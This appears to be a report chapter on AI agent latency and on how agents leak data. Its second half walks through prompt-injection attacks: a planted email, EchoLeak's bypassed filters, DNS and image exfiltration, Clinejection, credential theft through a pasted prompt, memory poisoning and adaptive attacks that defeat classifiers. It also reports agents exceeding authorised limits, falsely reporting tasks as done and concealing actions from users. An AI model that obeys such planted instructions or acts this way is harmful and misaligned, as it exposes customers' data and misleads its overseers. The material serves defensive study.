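Developers can also merge actions that usually occur together into one tool, such as finding a customer and then fetching her latest order. Each merge saves a model call, which takes about 4 seconds in the ten-step example. This only helps if the model chooses the merged tool. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, Liu, Kundu and Beerel (2026) extracted common sequences of calls from past runs and offered them to a Qwen model as extra tools. The model almost never picked them, and the agent became slightly slower and less accurate. Removing the separate tools would force the model to use the merged one, but the agent could then no longer do one action without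 the other.

### Faster and smaller models

Some providers sell faster generation at a higher price. According to Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, the model's fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If generation gets the full speed-up, the ten-step task takes 42 seconds instead of 60, or 30% less time.

A smaller model usually shortens both the first-token delay and the generation time, but it makes more mistakes, which add steps. Wei and colleagues therefore let a small model act by default and call a large one when there are signs of trouble. One lightweight classifier reads the last few steps and estimates whether the agent is stuck. A second looks for completed milestones, and when it finds one, a large model compares screenshots with the user's request. The second check matters because many failed runs ended with the small model reporting that it was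 done.

Using a small model and bringing in a large one only after something goes wrong cut latency by up to 45.8% and cost by up to 74.6%, with success rates comparable to those of the large model alone. However, the small model may already have done something irreversible, such as sending an email, before the large model steps in.

### Reused input and parallel calls

Prompt caching cuts the time to first token by reusing input that the server has already processed. The time saved grows with the length of the session. Suppose a prompt starts at 10,000 tokens, each later step adds 2,000, and the server processes 10,000 input tokens per second. Over ten steps, the server would process 190,000 tokens in 19 seconds without a cache, or 28,000 tokens in 2.8 seconds with one.

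Caching also saves money. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for ordinary input to Fable 5.2 and $0.20 per million for cached input. Very short prompts may not qualify for caching, but the minimum length can be low. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts it at 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5.

Some delay remains even when the server can reuse all of the earlier input, because the server removes a request from its active batch at every tool call and has to reschedule it afterwards (Nichols, Jekel and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*).

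Parallel tool calls reduce both tool time and the number of model calls. A model that supports them can request several actions in one output, and the harness runs them at the same time. Suppose three lookups take 2 seconds each and each model call takes 4. Running the lookups one after another, with a model call for each, takes 18 seconds, while running them in parallel takes a little over 6, because writing three requests makes the single model call slightly longer.

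The grinder firm's agent could look up the order and search for courier delays at the same time, but it can't write the reply until it has both results. Such dependence is common. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that only 15–25% of tool calls in two benchmarks could run in parallel with the call before them.

### Looking up a prebuilt action

An agent that gets the same requests every day can sometimes skip having the model decide which tools to call. The developer stores typical requests with the tool calls that answered them, leaving blanks for details such as the order number. An embedding model turns each stored request into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

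When a new request arrives, the harness computes its vector and finds the closest stored one. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the harness fills in the blanks in the stored calls and runs them. Otherwise, it sends the request to the model. The lookup takes very little time. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search over past cases and puts the embedding step at under 50 milliseconds.

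A false match makes the agent run the wrong stored action without a model checking it first. "Can I cancel my order?" and "Please cancel my order" are close in wording and topic, so their embeddings may be nearly the same. If the two are matched, a customer who only wanted to know the policy would lose her order. The damage is usually smaller if the stored action only reads data, though the agent may still answer from the wrong record.

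Suppose the firm gets 1,000 requests a day, 40% match a stored one, and 1% of those matches are false. At 4 seconds saved per match, the lookup saves customers about 27 minutes of waiting a day and produces four wrong actions. A stricter threshold reduces both the time saved and the errors. The lookup seems like a bad trade for refunds and cancellations but may be a good one for order tracking.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by using the retrieved cases only to guess the next action. The harness uses the guess if the main model then chooses the same action with the same arguments. This still requires the model call that a plain lookup skips, but the guessed tool call can run while the model is deciding.

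### Speculative execution

Nichols and colleagues describe a version of speculative execution that needs no changes to the model provider's servers:

1. The harness sends the prompt to the main model and, at the same moment, to a smaller and faster one.
2. The small model returns its guess at the next tool call, and the harness starts running it.
3. The main model finishes and outputs its own call.
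4. If the two calls match, the harness takes the result of the one already running. If they differ, it discards that result and runs the main model's call.

The expected saving depends on G, the time the main model needs to produce its call; g, the time the small model needs to guess it; T, the time the tool takes; and h, the hit rate, or share of steps on which the guess is right.

Without speculation, a step takes G + T. On a hit, the tool finishes at g + T, but the harness can't use the result until the main model confirms the call at time G. The step lasts until the later of the two, so a hit saves

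G + T − max(G, g + T) = min(T, G − g)

The saving is therefore either the tool's whole running time or the small model's head start, whichever is shorter. A miss saves nothing, which gives

expected saving per step = h × min(T, G − g)

In the ten-step example, G is 4 seconds and T is 2. If the small model takes 1 second to guess and is right half the time, each step saves 1 second on average and the task takes 50 seconds instead of 60. The average saving per step is 1.5 seconds out of 24, or 6%, with a 20-second tool, and about 1% with a tool that takes a tenth of a second.

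Nichols and colleagues prove that this method can never quite double an agent's speed, because at best it runs the shorter of two phases, the model's or the tool's, entirely during the longer one. The speedup is greatest when the two phases take about equally long.

The formula ignores the computing power that wrong guesses use and the fact that they can slow the main model down. Bai and colleagues add that guessing saves time only if the hit rate times the overlapped time exceeds the average overhead per step. The harness must also be able to discard a wrong guess without consequences, so these systems generally guess only actions that read data or that the harness can undo.

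#### Who makes the guess, and about what

Bai and colleagues' SPORK system uses the main model to predict its own next tool call. Just after the model starts reasoning, SPORK branches off a copy of the request and forces the model to write a tool call there immediately. With Qwen3-32B on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant questions, these predictions named the right tool 98.3% of the time but got all the arguments right only 7.6% of the time.

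A copy that branched off after 80% of the reasoning got the arguments right 61% of the time, but by then much less reasoning time was left for the tool to run alongside. SPORK therefore starts the tool as soon as the copy assigns a high enough probability to its guess. SPORK saves no time with a model that calls tools without reasoning first.

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that guess the result of the action in progress and start the next action on that basis. In chess, for example, a fast model predicts the opponent's move while the opponent is still choosing it, and the player begins to analyse replies. The basic algorithm makes no new guess during a step that it started early. Under the paper's assumptions, this limits the long-run time saving to h/(1 + h), where h is the fraction of guesses that are correct. A perfect guesser would therefore save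 at most half the time. The paper's best hit rate, 55%, would allow a saving of at most 35%, even if guesses took no time.

Li and colleagues try to raise the guesser's hit rate with a memory of past tasks. The memory records which actions tend to follow which, retrieves similar cases and lists the guesser's recurring mistakes. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with very repetitive actions, the hit rate rose from 16.3% to 40%. On WebArena, where agents use websites, it rose only from 19.8% to 23.7%.

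Liu and colleagues go further and skip some of the main model's decisions. A small model acts ahead of the main model in a copy of the environment. If its actions follow a familiar sequence and the main model agrees with the first of them, the harness can accept the rest without calling the main model. This saves model calls as well as tool time, but the actions may differ from those the main model would have chosen. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the agent completed 68 of 168 tasks with speculation and 70 without it.

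*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) predicts both actions and their results. It runs the predicted actions in copies of the sandbox, and keeps a copy only if the main model chooses the same action and the real environment still matches the state the copy started from.

| Study | Test | Reported gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | chess, shopping, web search | up to 20% less time | best result |
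| Nichols and colleagues | 32 agents on one server | up to 196 more tokens per second | server output, not waiting time |
| Bai and colleagues | GAIA | median 34.7 s to 31.2 s | timed runs with real web search |
| Li and colleagues | ALFWorld | 28% less time, over 50% with memory | estimated from hits |
| Liu and colleagues | phone-company support; AppWorld | 18.6%; 44.9% less time | timed runs, three graphics cards against one |
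| Chen and colleagues | Terminal-Bench | 11.8–32.5% less time | replay of recorded runs |

SPORK's 10% figure is probably the best guide to what a user would notice, because it comes from whole runs with real tools and a model that most teams could host. The larger figures depend on extra hardware, repetitive tasks or assumptions about how much time each hit saves.

#### Why a high hit rate can save little

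Chen and colleagues examined 1,921 runs on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks. Only 17% of tool calls lasted a second or more, but they accounted for 97% of all tool time. A guesser that got every short call right and every long one wrong would have a hit rate of 83% but could hide at most 3% of the tool time. The formula above doesn't account for this if it uses averages, because the hit rate on slow calls matters far more than the overall rate. AOSPEC therefore ranks its guesses about results by their probability multiplied by the tool time they would hide.

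The delay from long calls is also hard to hide. A test suite that runs for a minute can overlap with only a few seconds of the model's work, unless the harness starts it several steps early. Predicting that far ahead rarely works. In the same runs, the chance of predicting the next action exactly was 20.9%, and the chance for five in a row was 1.2%. AOSPEC tries to predict only the slow call, not the steps before it, which works if those steps leave the files unchanged.

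With a model that generates 100 tokens per second, AOSPEC cut the median task time from 229 to 204 seconds and the 99th percentile from 7,780 to 4,449 seconds. The average time saved was 11.8% at 50 tokens per second and 32.5% at 1,000, so this kind of speculation should become more useful as models get faster and tools take up a larger share of the total time.

### Voice agents

A caller can't do something else while a voice agent works, and people expect very quick replies. Levinson and Torreira's review of conversation research, *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (2015), puts the typical gap between speakers at about 200 milliseconds. Preparing a single word takes over 600 milliseconds, so listeners must start planning their answer before the other person has finished.

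The average gap between speakers' turns in conversation varies by language and method. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarises a study of ten languages that found averages of 7 milliseconds for Japanese, 469 for Danish and 208 overall. *Human turn-taking development* reports that another study, of 24 languages, found an average of only 59 milliseconds.

Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to go with unwelcome answers. In one call they quote, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence and answers himself, "Probably not." If the grinder firm's agent took two seconds to find an order while on the phone, it could sound as if it had bad news.

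#### Where the seconds go in a spoken reply

Developers build voice agents in two main ways. One is a chain in which one model converts speech to text, a language model generates the reply, and a third model converts the reply to speech. The other is a direct speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio.

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared two chains with GPT-Live, OpenAI's direct model. The chains used the same speech and language models but different open-source frameworks, Pipecat and LiveKit. A program played recorded lines from a truck company's representative negotiating a freight price and measured how long each agent took to answer.

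| | Pipecat chain | LiveKit chain | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 2.6 s | 3.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Without a tool call | 1.8 s | 2.1 s | 2.1 s |
| With a tool call | 2.8 s | 3.2 s | 3.1 s |
| Error rate on sums of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |

In the LiveKit chain, the system usually took 0.58 seconds to decide that the caller had finished. The language model took 0.68 seconds to begin its reply, and sending audio to LiveKit's server and back took about 0.64 seconds. Speech synthesis added more time. Speech recognition took about 0.24 seconds but didn't lengthen the wait, because it ran while the system was deciding whether the caller had finished. Pipecat was faster mainly because it ran on the same computer as the test program, an advantage it would partly lose in a real phone service.

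GPT-Live has no separate stages, yet it was not clearly faster than Pipecat. OpenAI advertises a delay of 0.8 seconds, and the median delay measured from the model's own timestamps was the same. But the network and OpenAI's service added a nearly constant 1.4 seconds that these timestamps don't include.

Even without tools, all three agents took at least about nine times as long as a person to respond. The test used one speaker's recordings and no telephone network, which would add delay.

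#### Knowing when the caller has finished

A voice agent has to tell whether the user has finished speaking or only paused to think. The usual method is to wait for a short silence and then use a small model to judge whether the sentence sounds complete. A longer wait reduces the risk of interrupting the user but slows every reply.

Pipecat waited for 0.2 seconds of silence and split the caller's lines 513 times, although it nearly always rejoined the pieces before answering. LiveKit waited for 0.55 seconds and split them only 43 times. But in 31% of its responses, LiveKit's detector wrongly predicted that the caller would keep talking, so LiveKit waited the maximum of 2.5 seconds.

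Listeners also say "ok" or "uh-huh" to show that they are following. Both chains nearly always stopped talking when they heard this, and sometimes treated the word as an answer. In one call, the representative had asked for 18,000 pesos. As the agent began to offer 16,500, the recording played "Ok", and the agent registered a deal. The chain had logged the agent's full message, which ended by asking whether they agreed, although only the start had played. The language model therefore took "Ok" as a reply to that question. In 15 test calls each, Pipecat registered a deal because of such a word three times, LiveKit twice, and GPT-Live never.

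#### Tool calls during a conversation

A tool call added about a second to the response time in all three systems, more than the difference between any two of them. The tools only checked or recorded the terms of a deal, so most of that second probably came from the additional model call. An agent can fill the delay with a phrase such as "let me check". GPT-Live often began speaking before the tool had returned, while the chains usually waited in silence.

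An agent that talks early may offer compensation that the tool has not recorded. GPT-Live did this in 61 of 77 calls, compared with 16 and 20 calls for the two chains. In one call, it offered 24,000 pesos, above the limit of 21,000, after the tool had rejected the amounts it had tried.

Tasks that need several tool calls take longer. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 100 recordings of real speakers, with simulated tools that responded instantly. The average time to a factual answer ranged from 4.25 seconds for Gemini Live 3.1 to 10.12 seconds for a chain of older OpenAI models. Gemini Live 3.1 also failed to respond to 22 of the recordings. Ultravox used filler speech, meant to cover the wait for an answer, in 88% of its responses and talked over the user in almost half of the conversations. It spoke the filler before calling the tool, which delayed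 the answer.

Some of these systems called tools before the user had finished speaking, and Grok did so in about 42% of cases. Like speculative execution, this saves time, but people change their minds mid-sentence ("to New York, actually, make that Boston"). The best system handled only 59% of such corrections properly.

Success rates on spoken tasks have risen quickly but depend heavily on the test. In March, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found that voice agents completed 31–51% of customer-service tasks with clear audio, while a text model completed 85%. Later that year, the best of five agents tested in *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) passed 49% of scenarios ranging from banking to walking directions. In November, *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cited a score of 84.7% for GPT-Live on English voice tasks.

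A system can do well on such scores and still give callers a poor conversation. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 systems separately on accuracy and on the caller's experience, including timing. None passed more than half of its conversations on both measures, even though the test allowed longer waits when the agent used a tool.

He et al. tested how agents handle slow tools. The user made five requests at once, and the slowest tool took a minute, so the agent had to keep talking while the tools ran. In some conversations, the user then added a request, withdrew one or asked for one result first. The best of five commercial agents delivered all the required results in only 55% of these conversations. When the user interrupted an agent that was reading out results, four of the five left out at least 23% of the information on average.

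## How agents leak data: prompt injection and ordinary oversharing

An agent can leak private data by following instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads. It can also leak data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Either way, the data usually leaves through tools and permissions that the agent's owner granted, so the leak is hard to spot.

### An injected email, step by step

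Suppose an attacker emails the grinder firm posing as a customer. The email opens with a plausible question about a broken grinder, but further down it includes a passage that looks like part of the firm's own procedure and calls for other customers' details.

1. The model requests the new mail, and the harness pastes the whole email into the next prompt. The attacker's text is now in the same context as the firm's standing instructions.
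2. Normally the model would now request the sender's record. With the attacker's passage in the context, it may request other customers' records instead.
3. The harness checks the request against its rules. The tool is on the list and the inputs have the right format, so the harness runs the search, and the names and addresses enter the context.
4. The model writes a reply containing them, and the harness sends it to the person who wrote in.

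The agent had permission for all of these calls. A rule against emailing unknown addresses would not have helped, because the agent's job is to answer people who write in. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that after an attack of this kind, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has privileges that the attacker lacks, and the attacker gets it to use them on his behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable".

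### Why filtering is hard

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping user input separate from the command. Prompts have no equivalent separation, so a developer who labels an email as data only adds more text for the model to process.

The developer could instead scan incoming mail and block anything that looks like an attack. David C advises against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction. Filtering a support inbox is even harder because honest emails also contain instructions. A customer might write "Please send the replacement to my sister's address" as a normal request, but someone else could send the same sentence to steal the item. To tell the two apart, the filter would need information about what the sender is entitled to, which the wording of the email often doesn't provide.

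Filters still stop some attacks. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. But he fears that prompt injection could bring the industry a wave of attacks like that of SQL injection, without an equivalent of the parameterised query to end it. SQL injection attacks first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and it took years of breaches before safer defaults made them rare.

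### Willison's three conditions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The support agent meets all three because it has access to customer records, reads mail from strangers, and can send replies and search the web.

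Removing any one of these three abilities prevents the theft. If the agent can't read customer records, an attacker may still hijack it but will find nothing worth stealing. If it reads only text that the firm wrote, the attacker has nowhere to put instructions. If it can't send anything out, it may still collect the records, but they stay inside the firm.

A tool that only reads web pages can also send information, because a web address can contain data and the server that receives the request can record it. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a 2025 demonstration against the note-taking service Notion, in which hidden text in a PDF led the agent to put client data into an address and pass it to the search tool. Data can leak the same way when an image loads or the user clicks a link.

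A user can also create these conditions by accident, such as by connecting one MCP server for mail and another for files, each of which seems reasonable alone. Sometimes a single server meets all the conditions. GitHub's official one could open private code, publish changes where an attacker could see them, and read public issues, which anyone can file.

Willison lists 14 products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which he had seen this type of flaw between April 2023 and February 2025. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, mostly by blocking the route by which data could leave. OpenAI has since added a setting, Lockdown Mode, that limits outgoing requests. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes it as a sound approach, but it doesn't keep injections out of what ChatGPT reads, so an injection can still make an answer wrong. An agent with more powerful tools could still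 delete a record or approve a refund on an attacker's instructions, because Willison's conditions concern only data theft.

Microsoft instead lets administrators remove untrusted content by stopping its Copilot assistant from drawing on external emails, though the setting is off by default, according to Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*. This could suit a company whose staff mostly ask about internal documents, but the grinder firm's agent needs external emails to do its job.

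### EchoLeak

Researchers had demonstrated prompt injection well before companies deployed agents widely. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces it to Perez and Ribeiro, who in 2022 described attacks that replaced a model's task or extracted its hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues used hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules.

Reddy and Gujral study a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and both companies disclosed it in June.

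The attacker only had to send an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The instructions in it led Copilot to add an image to its answer, with sensitive details from the context written into the image's web address. The employee's app loaded the image automatically, and the request carried the details to the attacker's server. Three safeguards should have prevented this:

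- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like an ordinary request to a human colleague.
- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but it approved a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch other pages on request.

The email also contained an instruction not to mention it. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

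Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from a production system. That claim seems too strong, because Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer, and Willison's list includes production systems from two years earlier. EchoLeak stood out because the victim didn't have to click on anything.

### Cases from 2026

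Copilot has had similar flaws since. In June, Underhill (2026) reported one that needed a single click, in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Simonovich (2026) disclosed three more in *ReLeak* on 3 December, none of which needed a click. The attacks again started with an email that the target never had to open, and the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft had fixed all three flaws by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

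A series of flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records, comes closest to the grinder firm's situation. Many companies put a Salesforce form on their website, and whatever a visitor types goes straight into the customer database. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security hid instructions in such a form. An agent that later read the record sent out other people's email addresses through an image from a domain that Salesforce still approved. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it. Salesforce corrected its list of approved domains and added a control, Trusted URLs, to stop agents from producing links to unknown sites.

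The following April, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) reported that another firm, Capsule Security, had found injections through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. SalesBleed followed in September. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how researchers at Zenity Labs used the same kind of form and got past Trusted URLs with the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of site names. Looking up a name sends it to a server run by the domain's owner, along with any data hidden in the name. Their agent leaked company names and deal sizes, but could have leaked anything its query tool could reach. Salesforce had fixed the bypass in August.

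Blocking one route for leaking data had protected customers against the 2025 attack but not against the next one. Attackers could still inject prompts through a public form, which has to accept text from anyone.

All of these were demonstrations by security researchers, but a real attacker has also used prompt injection against Cline, which makes a coding agent. Cline used an AI bot to sort the problem reports that anyone can post to its GitHub page. On 9 February, the researcher Adnan Khan published a way to exploit the bot, and eight days later an unknown attacker used the same flaw, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The attacker put the injection in the title of a report. Combined with weaknesses in how Cline built its software and stored its credentials, the injection gave the attacker a token for publishing new versions of Cline's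 command-line tool.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that someone used a compromised token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads by then. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was probably small, but the attacker could have used the same token to install something much worse on those machines.

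*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Nobody knows how often such attempts succeed. Vendors often say they know of no exploitation, but this is less reassuring than it would be after an ordinary break-in, because a successful injection can leave a log full of permitted actions.

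### When the user carries the injection

In a direct injection, the user is sometimes the attacker. The delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers found they could make it swear at them. The incident was embarrassing but did little harm. It would have been far more serious if the bot could read every customer's record, because the bot would then have had much more access than the person typing.

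An attacker can also trick the user into giving the agent a malicious prompt. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this on the company's own staff by emailing an employee what looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one setup step was to read the file containing the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

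Once the employee had pasted this prompt, the attack succeeded 24 out of 25 times, so the model offered almost no protection against it. That figure covers only one successful prompt. The overall success rate of such attacks also depends on how many employees would paste the text and how many attackers could write it.

Anthropic says its defences inside the model depend heavily on what the user wants, and here the user had apparently asked for the transfer. It believes a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. Only a limit outside the model, such as a block on the outgoing request or on reading the credentials file, would have stopped the transfer.

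Employees paste text from emails, forums and colleagues into internal agents, so an agent that never reads outside mail can still receive an outsider's instructions. This weakens one of the precautions companies rely on, which is to keep an agent for internal use.

After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the direct injection could now become an indirect one. The staff added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

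### Leaks without an attacker

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see. The problem, according to security experts cited by John (2026) in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, is how much they have permission to see. Suppose a manager at the grinder firm saved a list of planned redundancies in a folder and accidentally shared it with all staff. Nobody opens the folder for years. Then a clerk asks the assistant what is changing in her department next year, and it finds the list in seconds. The permissions were always wrong, but they did little harm while people had to know where to look.

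Labeling a file as confidential doesn't necessarily stop an agent from revealing its contents. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, explains that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" without any Copilot rule that uses the label. Even with a rule in place, he warns, information can leak through citations, file titles and documents that users upload to a prompt. Many sensitive files have no label. Microsoft plans a control that would keep such files and emails out of its Cowork agent's answers if its systems have already classified them as sensitive, but Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date.

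Permissions can also conflict. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a restricted complaint file and to post to a channel that the whole firm can see. If it posts a summary of the complaint there, everyone can read what only two managers could read before, even though each setting was correct on its own. One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed was still struggling with such conflicts.

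#### Model providers and other outside services

If the model runs on a provider's servers, every step sends the provider the whole context. In the five-step grinder case, the provider receives the customer's email four times and her record three times. A contract can forbid the provider to train on this data, but the data still leaves the firm. For this reason, some of the companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed ran weaker models on their own machines.

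Customer data may also reach companies other than the model provider. When the support agent checks for courier delays, it needs to search only for the courier and the region. If the model also puts the customer's name and street into the query, the search company receives them without anyone having attacked the agent, and the customer will probably never find out.

#### Logs

Investigating an attack requires good records. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. For the support agent, logging all of this would create a second copy of every email and customer record it handles. A technician without access to the customer database may be able to read much of it in the log.

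Leaving the text out of the log would protect customers, but the firm could then see only that the agent had looked up 50 records, not the email that caused it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text briefly and let very few people read it. The firm should also keep its other agents from reading the log, since any attack text in it could affect them too.

### Memory between sessions

Many products now save notes about users and past tasks, and the harness loads them into later prompts. This memory makes an assistant more useful, but it also gives private data more chances to leak. For example, a customer might tell a support agent that she is returning a grinder because she is in hospital. If the agent saves this in a memory shared across customers, it could reveal the detail in a reply to someone else. Separate memories for each customer would prevent that, provided the agent identifies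 the customer correctly.

Memory also gives an attacker something to steal. Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat remembers details from earlier conversations and can open web pages. To prevent theft, Anthropic let it open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. In July, Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had exploited those links. His website got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following a series of links, one for each letter. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links.

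An attacker can also plant instructions in an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that in August the security company Varonis described an attack on Copilot that combined malicious links with this kind of memory poisoning, and that Microsoft has since patched the vulnerability. Anthropic expects the problem to grow because agents are keeping more between sessions, including project instructions, working folders and the state of scheduled tasks. An injection that gets into any of these is loaded again each time the agent starts.

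Willison's three conditions therefore don't have to hold at the same time. The grinder firm could have its agent read strangers' emails on Monday without access to customer records, then work on the records and send replies on Tuesday without reading new mail. Each session looks safe by itself. But if the agent saves a note containing an attacker's instructions on Monday, it will load that note on Tuesday, when it can both read the records and send them out.

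## How often attacks succeed, and what defences inside the model achieve

Developers try to make a model ignore planted instructions, mainly by training it on examples of attacks. Many also add a classifier, a second model that screens what the agent reads. Both lower the attack success rate, which still depends heavily on the test. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the rate ranged from 0% to nearly 79%, depending on what the agent was doing and how many attempts the attacker had.

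### Training, classifiers and prompts

A developer trains a model to resist injection by giving it tasks with instructions planted in some of the text, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task without following them. The attacks need to be varied, or the model may learn to resist only those used in its training. OpenAI generates them with another model, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for prompts that made a defending model violate higher-priority instructions, then used those attacks to improve GPT-5.6.

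This worked well against at least one technique, fake chain of thought, in which the attacker writes text that imitates the model's reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A classifier reads an email, web page or tool result and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate is above a threshold, the harness can withhold the text or stop the task. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also delays more honest customers. If the grinder firm gets 1,000 honest emails a day and the classifier flags 1% of them, ten customers a day wait for a person to read their message.

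The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model is less likely to deviate from that request.

### Why fixed attacks give misleading results

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that running a defence against a list of known attacks, the easiest way to test it, is far too weak a test because real attackers adapt. They took 12 recent defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, and tuned attacks against each one. In their search method, a language model writes variations of an attack, a program scores each one against the defence, and the next round starts from the better ones.

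On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search attack 96%. The search attack also beat three of four classifiers more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

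Many of the attacks that got past the classifiers looked like routine office text. One was a note about a company policy that required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file.

A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time, but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from text in the results and not from the user. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. The better attacks included a line telling any system that was summarising the text to ignore the attack's instructions, so the harmful call appeared only in the first run.

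Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tests, the participants as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These attackers had the advantage of plenty of computing power, and in the classifier tests their search program also received the classifier's confidence score after each try. A stranger emailing the grinder firm would see only the reply, if one came. The rates above 90% are therefore a poor forecast of how often attacks on a deployed agent would succeed, but they show that a good result against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

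They think that training on a fixed set of attacks fails for much the same reason as testing on one. In earlier work on image recognition, training gave real robustness only when researchers kept optimising new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against attacks of the same kind. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red is closer to this method, so it may resist attacks better than Meta SecAlign did. Attackers who work differently from GPT-Red could still find gaps.

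### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public test of this kind of attack. Gray Swan, an AI security company, offered $40,000 in prizes to anyone who could hijack agents built on 13 models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon helped design the test and had models in it, but participants saw only anonymised model names.

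Each of the 41 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary task. In one, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker had to make the agent mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what had happened from the user in its final reply.

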